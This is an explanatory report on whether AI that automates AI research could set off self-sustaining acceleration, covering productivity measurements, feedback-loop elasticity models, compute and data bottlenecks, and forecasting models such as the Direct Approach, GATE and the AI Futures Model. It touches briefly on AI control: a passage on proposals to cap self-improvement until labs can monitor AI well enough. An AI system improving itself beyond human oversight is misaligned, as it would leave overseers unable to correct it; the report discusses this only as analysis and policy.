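Companies and outside researchers have measured AI's effect on real work in several ways, and the results range from a slowdown to a hundredfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the figures in the table. The code count comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the share of work that Claude leads comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026. The last row comes from Globaia's summary of a METR review.

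| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR study, 2025 | AI slowed experienced developers down | Work on open-source software |
| METR survey, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' own estimates |
| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | About 4 times | Its staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
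| OpenAI, July 2026 | 100-fold rise in six months | Share of research compute used for internal coding by AI |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Share of research and development work led by Claude |
| METR review of Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2 times | Pace of model improvement |

OpenAI's figure measures how many more chips the company now thinks AI coding is worth, not what it got in return. Lines of code are closer to an output, but writing code is only one step in research. In the earlier example, the lab could prepare eight times as many experiments and still find no more improvements, because it had no more chips to run them on and no better way to choose among them. Some of the extra code may also go into products, internal tools or tests. AI also still does badly at parts of the job that lines of code don't measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues,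 recent models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

The 26% figure has different weaknesses. Anthropic had its own models rate who led each piece of work, and people still supervised Claude. A commenter on a Redwood Research post also argues that such measures are nearly useless because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 74 projects a month, and Claude adds 26 that nobody would have paid a person to do. Claude then leads 26% of the work, but the important projects take as long as before. If Claude instead took over 26 of 100 existing projects and freed people for the hardest ones, the same percentage could mean a large speed-up.

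Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work would not show how much faster research moves, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that the productivity gain was fourfold and guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about 40-fold. If each doubling of productivity multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.8-fold by Redwood's guess and 1.3-fold by Anthropic's estimate.

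METR's review is more useful because it looked at how fast the models themselves were improving. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers. If that is right, either Claude became much more useful to staff between April and October, or Anthropic had underestimated how much progress speeds up when work gets done faster.

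METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. But Anthropic's total compute was still growing, so the speed-up doesn't show how much AI labour would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

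## Can AI that improves AI research outrun the bottlenecks?

AI that helps with AI research creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress can keep speeding up even when the supply of chips and researchers stops growing. A rough calibration from September 2026 puts the loop below that strength, but the data are so poor that a plausible change to one number reverses the result.

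When AI improves AI research, a bottleneck that always cuts the pace of discovery by the same proportion only delays an acceleration, however large the cut. But if the bottleneck tightens as AI improves, it weakens the feedback loop and can stop the acceleration altogether.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues begin with economist Charles Jones's 1995 growth model. Algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves at a rate $\dot{A}$, which depends on the number of researchers and on $A$ itself. If $A$ doubles and $\dot{A}$ also doubles, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If $\dot{A}$ more than doubles, meaning that its elasticity with respect to $A$ is above 1, the percentage rises and progress speeds up with no extra researchers.

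Suppose the elasticity is 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite within eight years, though physical limits would stop the growth first. If the elasticity is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find.

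AI adds a second route from $A$ to $\dot{A}$. Better algorithms raise the capability of models, $C$, and more capable models make more discoveries. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate routes add up, so progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%, then 1% more efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.6% through AI. Adding a direct effect of 0.5% brings the total to 1.1%.

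To use the data that exist, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort $R$. AI capability then affects discovery only through $R$. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by $1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}}_{\text{returns to research}} \cdot\ \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

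We can call the left-hand side the loop strength, $s$. A loop strength below 1 still speeds up research. With training compute fixed, efficiency eventually grows $1/(1-s)$ times as fast as it would from outside inputs alone. A loop strength of 0.5 doubles the pace and 0.8 makes it five times as fast, but in both cases progress slows once the outside inputs stop growing. So if AI has doubled the pace of research at a company, that doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

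Full automation is also not part of the condition. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion of intelligence, but in this model it might not if ideas get harder to find fast enough. Progress could also accelerate greatly before AI does all the research, and METR (2026) criticised a risk report from Anthropic partly for overlooking such an acceleration.

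### How a shortage weakens the loop

Each bottleneck lowers one of the elasticities. If AI can't do some essential part of research, or if experimental or inference compute is scarce, a better model adds less research effort, which lowers $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. A shortage of training compute or data lowers $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, because better algorithms then add less capability.

The table shows how quickly this can happen when compute is fixed and labour, including AI labour, keeps growing. Labour and compute start with equal weights, so labour's elasticity starts at 0.5. The last column assumes the loop starts at 1.5.

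| σ between labour and compute | Labour's elasticity after 10-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth | Growth in labour before the loop falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 32-fold |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never falls |

In the bottom row, halving the compute would cut the rate of discovery by 29% but would not weaken the feedback loop. In the top row, the acceleration ends once the labour supply has doubled. Tom Davidson, who puts σ between 0.83 and 1, argues in the Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks that compute probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well stop it after a few factors of ten.

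### The calibration

On a steady growth path, the returns to research equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use the estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff and experimental compute have each grown about threefold a year, so the returns equal 1.

For $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, doubling the training compute raises the index by about 4.5 points. If better algorithms work just like extra compute, doubling efficiency does the same. Defining $C$ as the exponential of the index turns this slope into an elasticity of 6.5. (If the best algorithms need large training runs, the true value with fixed compute is lower.)

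The condition becomes $\varepsilon_{R,C} > 1/6.5$, or about 0.15. Gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if returns are 1. The loop sustains itself if each point gained adds enough research effort to gain the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

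To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. The newer model scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out at

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

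or 9% per point, for a loop strength of 0.56. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a 12-fold gain.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

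Research effort also includes compute. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold gain in people's productivity only doubles effort, so the gain per point is about 4%. That agrees better with Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

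But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How easily the result flips

The returns to research are just as uncertain. The table shows the loop strength at different values of the two growth rates underlying these returns, for gains of 9% and 4% per point.

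| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 9% | Loop strength at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

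If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as the Epoch AI essay estimates, and research effort still triples, each ECI point has to add only 7% for progress to accelerate by itself. The 9% gain exceeds that, so this would already be happening.

That combination is doubtful because it pairs a recent estimate of algorithmic progress with older growth rates for research inputs. If research effort has grown more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop at 9% falls below 1 again. OpenAI's compute spending alone grew that fast after ChatGPT launched, and each dollar bought more compute every year. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding also rose 100-fold, which suggests much faster growth in AI labour, though from an unknown starting level.

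Labs also have good reason to buy more research compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the speed-up it found to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute in step with AI's contribution, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to below 50%. Tadepalli infers this from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

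Spending could provide another estimate of the gain per point. Based on figures from 2023, a model one ECI point better is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold, and a quarter to a half to reach the 7% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still low.

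The loop was probably below 1 at the time of the calibration, mainly because 9% is a generous estimate of the gain. But the margin is too small to rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that no possible bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it.

### Spurts

Even a feedback loop that starts above 1 may later drop below 1. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, so the easy parts can improve quickly until the hard parts limit overall progress.

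In the earlier example, two training processes each use 50 units of compute. Suppose AI can improve only one of them. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to that process's efficiency equals the process's share of total compute, which falls from 50% to 9% once the process needs only 5 units. By then the feedback loop has lost more than four fifths of its strength, although overall efficiency has risen only 1.8-fold. The loop recovers only if AI learns to improve the other process too.

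Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an improvement takes little compute, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes expensive training runs, such as designing a new architecture. In METR's test with NanoGPT, AI agents found improvements that took little compute to check, and then their progress levelled off. This looks like a short burst of the first kind of gain. A forecaster who extrapolated from the agents' first week would have greatly overestimated their later progress.

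### Getting better only at AI research

An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI doesn't have to be good at medicine, management or building houses. If skill in those other areas depends on scarce data, AI research could speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithmic efficiency must keep improving them. Suppose the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. Broad acceleration requires the difference between these numbers to exceed 1, but it is only $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$, so algorithms improve ever faster while broad capabilities do not.

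This boundary could move, however. A system that is good only at checkable research might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples. That would relieve the data shortage that had kept the acceleration narrow, so the narrow phase could be short.

### Loops through the economy

The analysis so far has held compute and data fixed, but better AI earns revenue and attracts investment, which pay for more of both. These economic loops matter most when compute is scarce, because extra chips are then worth a great deal to a lab. The same shortage that weakens the software loop therefore strengthens the loop that runs through revenue and chip purchases. That loop can run only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips.

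These loops look stronger in AI companies' revenue, which has typically grown about threefold a year, than in the wider economy, where AI's effect is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

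When there are several loops, checking each one separately isn't enough. Suppose researchers work on two kinds of algorithm, one that reduces the compute needed to train models and one that reduces the compute needed to run them. A 1% rise in the level of either kind raises its own rate of discovery by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither would accelerate alone. But if both levels rise by 1%, each rate of discovery rises by 1.1%, so together they do accelerate.

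In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to a whole economy. They build a matrix of how strongly an increase in each thing that accumulates, such as software, chip technology or capital, speeds up the growth of every other. They then look for the mix of increases that speeds up additions to each of these in the same proportions as the mix itself. Growth accelerates if a 1% rise in that mix speeds up additions to everything in it by more than 1%, which is equivalent to the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeding one.

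Whether the economy passes this test depends on labour's share of income, how fast research in each sector runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI automates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the threshold is only 13% of tasks if AI automates the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate, the same amplification that a loop below 1 produces. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much toward the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has suffered much less from diminishing returns. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

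These thresholds are low because the model sets σ between tasks at 1, so the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. With a lower σ, a large increase in AI labour would weaken its own links, as in the table above. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the weakening, but the 13% figure doesn't include that requirement. An economy just past the threshold might also take many decades to change dramatically. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's research doesn't mean the threshold has been passed, because the 13% would have to apply in every sector, including factories and building sites.

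Forethought estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress after AI research is automated. It puts the odds at about 50% for the software loop alone, rising to 65% for AI that improves chip designs and 80% for AI that expands chip production. The more likely loops are also slower, since a new chip design takes longer to reach users than new software, and a new factory takes longer still.

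### The case that acceleration is near

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic, argue that AI could keep making research faster even if its judgement about which problems matter never became good. They accept that AI still lacks this judgement, but argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. People could then spend their time on choosing the direction of research while AI does the rest.

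Their evidence is strongest for work with a clear target. Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Much of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding jobs in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, though another Claude model judged the results.

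In one project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Using $18,000 of compute, they achieved 97% of the possible performance gain, while two human researchers achieved 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In one test, Claude chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears, because the test used only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. When the researcher's choice was already good, models beat it only about 20% of the time.

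Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* bases its argument on returns to research instead. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the returns to that effort above 1. If AI did all the research, returns that high could be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. The essay treats fixed compute as a serious obstacle, along with training time, since each generation of AI could take months to train.

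In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These forecasts are about different events, and the older ones came before most of the evidence above.

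### The case that it will stall

The sceptical essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* says that AI already filters data, writes better code and builds experiments, but suggests that better AI may do less to overcome many of the remaining barriers than people assume. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) explains why this could happen. AI's effect on research depends on how well it performs its tasks, what share of all tasks it performs, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI is already superb at half the tasks, making it even better at them adds little to research progress.

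Once Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck, and staff had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue. AI can also relieve some of these bottlenecks. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it would have missed the rest, so it can't replace human reviewers where mistakes are serious.

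Other sceptics expect a shortage of compute to end the acceleration. One of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, for example, that more thinking can't replace near-frontier experiments. Economic loops could relieve that shortage only while investors keep paying, and the economy may not grow fast enough to support ever larger budgets. Anthropic's essay lists a shortage of chips or energy among the ways progress could stall, along with the possibility that scaling doesn't produce good judgement. It calls a stall unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed yet. This is weak evidence against a stall, since a loop can weaken for some time before the trend visibly slows.

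Politics could also interrupt the loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through over three years. AI companies may also slow down on purpose. Responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Kaplan writes that they must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. Pachocki proposes that each lab set limits based partly on its models' pretraining loss and not cross them until it can monitor AI well enough. Unlike a cap on chips, a limit on loss would also restrain gains from better pretraining algorithms. But labs could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

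## How do the main forecasting models treat bottlenecks?

Most models of AI progress treat compute as the basic input, and they differ in how much a shortage of one input reduces the value of the others. They usually leave out data shortages and construction delays. Correcting assumptions about bottlenecks has moved their forecasts by years, but the largest published shift comes from how one model extrapolates a benchmark trend.

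### Inputs that multiply

The simplest of these models is the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In each simulated future, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

$$A_t \cdot I_t \cdot F_t > T$$

where $A_t$ is algorithmic efficiency, $I_t$ is spending on the largest training run, $F_t$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys and $T$ is the effective compute required.

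Spending and algorithmic efficiency follow their past trends until they approach a ceiling. If the trend value is $v$ and the ceiling is $l$, the model uses $l(1-e^{-v/l})$, so an input is at 63% of its ceiling when its trend value equals the ceiling. The ceiling on spending for a single training run is a share of world output, with an 80% range from 0.014% to 1.5%, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The median ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is about 160,000 times its starting level.

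The model doesn't include limits on power, chip production or data, or any help from AI with research. In the model, a shortage of one input also never makes another less useful. For example, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles effective compute, however little money there is.

With its default settings, the forecasting model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. The compute requirement $T$ is much more uncertain than the inputs. Epoch AI derived it from how much of a language model's scientific writing a judge would have to read to tell it from a human expert's. To pass as an expert for more text, a language model needs a loss closer to the lowest possible one. Passing for ten times as much text takes about 3 million times the compute with the original Chinchilla constants, or about 400,000 times with Besiroglu and colleagues' later corrections. Epoch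 AI's 80% range for the length of text is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI narrows the resulting range for $T$, but it is still vastly wider than the 100-fold range for the spending ceiling.

### Models in which AI helps with research

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model of 2023 added the missing feedback. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explains how Davidson's model works. The model divides research on software and chips into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Research effort depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers. More effort improves software, with diminishing returns, and better software multiplies the effect of training compute. Progress can therefore slow because AI can't yet do some tasks or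 because there are too few chips for experiments.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated growth rates, the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this approach to the world economy. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and more of each. This raises economic output, part of which pays for more AI. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand quickly, and users can set limits on hardware efficiency or include a fixed resource such as land.

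*GATE* leaves out data. It also reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, so it can't represent methods that help only in large training runs. In the model, the list of tasks in the economy stays fixed, and only AI raises productivity.

The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's ceiling formula, unlimited AI output on half of all tasks would raise total output about threefold. This assumes that displaced workers never work again, which is one of GATE's two options. The other is that they all move to the remaining tasks, which raises the ceiling to about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the two ceilings would be 37-fold and about 370-fold. (These rough figures ignore capital and land.)

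GATE also implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once, which is about a fifth of world output and 25 times what companies now spend on AI in a year. This is implausible as a forecast, and the chip industry could not fill such an order. The figure is so high because the model calculates how an ideal planner would maximise people's consumption over time, and by default this planner knows in advance what the investment will achieve. Real investors' uncertainty limits how much compute anyone can buy. GATE has optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that investors can't capture, and both should reduce investment. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project.

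### Coding, experiments and research taste

AI Futures Project published its first models in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*. The *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated METR's time horizon to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a lab would be if its programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. AI 2027's version of the time horizon counts a task only if the AI does it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, so expensive inference compute could delay the superhuman coder.

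For the period after that, a separate takeoff model estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up research. It held compute fixed throughout.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both. In this model, progress depends on programming, experimental compute and research taste (judgement about which experiments to run). Faster programming helps less as a lab runs short of compute for experiments. A very fast takeoff therefore usually requires AI to keep improving its research taste quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

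In the old takeoff model, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if taste is the only thing improving. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 2.8 years in the old model and 7.4 years in the new one. The result is very uncertain, since successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations. Compute also keeps growing in the new model, so progress continues even when the feedback from taste is weak.

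The new model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. It leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, adjusts the results by hand for these gaps. Lifland moved the median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model. But Lifland raised the chance that superintelligence follows within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because AI could speed up chip production. Labs with abundant AI labour could also turn to research that needs less compute.

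The forecasts moved earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

In its next update, AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon for predicting this date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much faster AI makes programmers. In the simplest version of the latter, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are a twofold speed-up in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. The wait is then

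$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast with AI in mid-2026, the wait would be 33 months. This simple formula has no explicit bottlenecks, so a shortage would appear only as a longer doubling time. The full model does allow for changes in compute and staff.

All three methods give similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak evidence that the underlying model of compute and research handles bottlenecks correctly, because all three methods feed into that model and the same three people chose the settings.

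The update also added the time labs need to train a new model before they can benefit from most algorithmic improvements, which the earlier version had left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case the forecasting model leaves out other steps that can't run in parallel.

### Which assumptions move the dates?

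AI Futures Project has published the most useful breakdown of how these assumptions affect a forecast. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The table combines this breakdown with changes to other models. Its last row is from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

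| Source of disagreement | Change in the model | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and compute | Experimental compute added as an input to research | Superhuman coder about 1 year later |
| Returns to research | Diminishing returns added, and less help from early AI | Superhuman coder about 2 years later |
| Compute growth | Slower growth in compute and staff | Superhuman coder about 1 year later |
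| Compute growth | Faster growth in compute and algorithms in Davidson's model | AGI about a decade earlier |
| Omitted delays | Time to retrain models added | Somewhat slower takeoff, with no figure for the effect |
| Shape of the time-horizon trend | One setting changed in the AI Futures Model | Automated coder in 2049 instead of 2028 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of σ, because the first row compares a model in which only labour drives research with one that also includes compute. The two-year shift in the second row also combines several changes, including the correction of a bug that had made AI's help grow too quickly in the old model. Updated estimates, mostly of the time horizon, account for the remaining year of the five-year revision.

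The setting in the last row controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the one before. Changing it can move the forecast by 21 years, more than four times the size of the entire revision. Two forecasters who agreed about every bottleneck could therefore still produce forecasts about two decades apart because they interpret a longer time horizon differently. METR's simpler alternative has 8 settings instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon in this way.

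No one appears to have published a run of any of these models that tightens two constraints separately and then together. The closest result is the one-year delay from slower growth in both compute and staff, but AI Futures Project did not separate the two effects.

The Direct Approach formula shows why such a run would be useful. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute to reach some milestone, and each year spending grows 2.5-fold, FLOP per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. AI then reaches the milestone in 3.9 years. If spending stops growing, the delay is 2.5 years. If spending keeps growing but algorithmic efficiency doubles half as often, the delay is 1.2 years. If both happen, the delay is 6.5 years, much longer than the sum of the two. The shortages don't interact within the formula, but each one leaves less growth to reach the same 10,000-fold increase.

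### How the forecasts have fared

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that AI had progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. AI's speed-up of software research was well behind most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think they overestimated it at the start. The constraints missing from the original model affect this part of the forecast most, since diminishing returns and scarce experimental compute both reduce the benefit of AI labour.

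Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead judges that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, based on METR's finding in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two assessments differ in date and in what they measure. METR's figure covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

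The more cautious forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would probably slow within a year or two, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning very quickly and could not keep doing so once it used most of their training compute. The time horizon had recently been doubling about every four months, and by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The slowdown had not appeared by then, although Kokotajlo's two years run until the end of 2027. If compute for reinforcement learning did become harder to expand, companies found other ways to keep improving their models.

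Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. Cotra acknowledges in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the time horizon forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March. Cotra later thought AI had also disproved the prediction that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on closer inspection this was more ambiguous.

Forecasters can underestimate the pace of AI progress even when they don't expect a bottleneck. Davidson's date of 2040 was too late because compute and algorithms grew faster than the model assumed, even though it already accounted for AI helping with research. Forecasters who predicted that good English text would run out by 2024 did expect a bottleneck, but they didn't foresee that developers would find more usable text and rely more on reinforcement learning.

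A survey for AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI graded them. The median forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research and one of difficult mathematics. They were too low for cybersecurity (62% against an actual 82%) and computer use (60% against 73%), and too high for one coding test (88% against 81%). People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

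The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Revenue helps pay for compute, so anyone who used the median forecast to predict when a lack of money would limit AI would have predicted too early a date.

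The longer-range dates can't be checked yet. The Direct Approach gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, so the fact that it hasn't arrived is very weak evidence against the model.

### Judgements beside the models

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

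Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, so most of the acceleration would have to come from better methods. For example, if compute had grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown 12-fold a year. Tripling that pace would mean fitting three years of growth into one, or about 1,700-fold a year. If compute still grew fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 430-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 5.5 times as many doublings.

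The groups mostly agreed about what evidence would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. High scores on day-long research tasks would make little difference, partly because many participants already expected them. These medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

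The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where it has solved major problems despite little sign that it can ask important new questions. Patel argues that AI research depends even less on such questions, because labs care mainly about whether a method works. An AI that patiently combined known ideas could make a lot of progress. Patel cites researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

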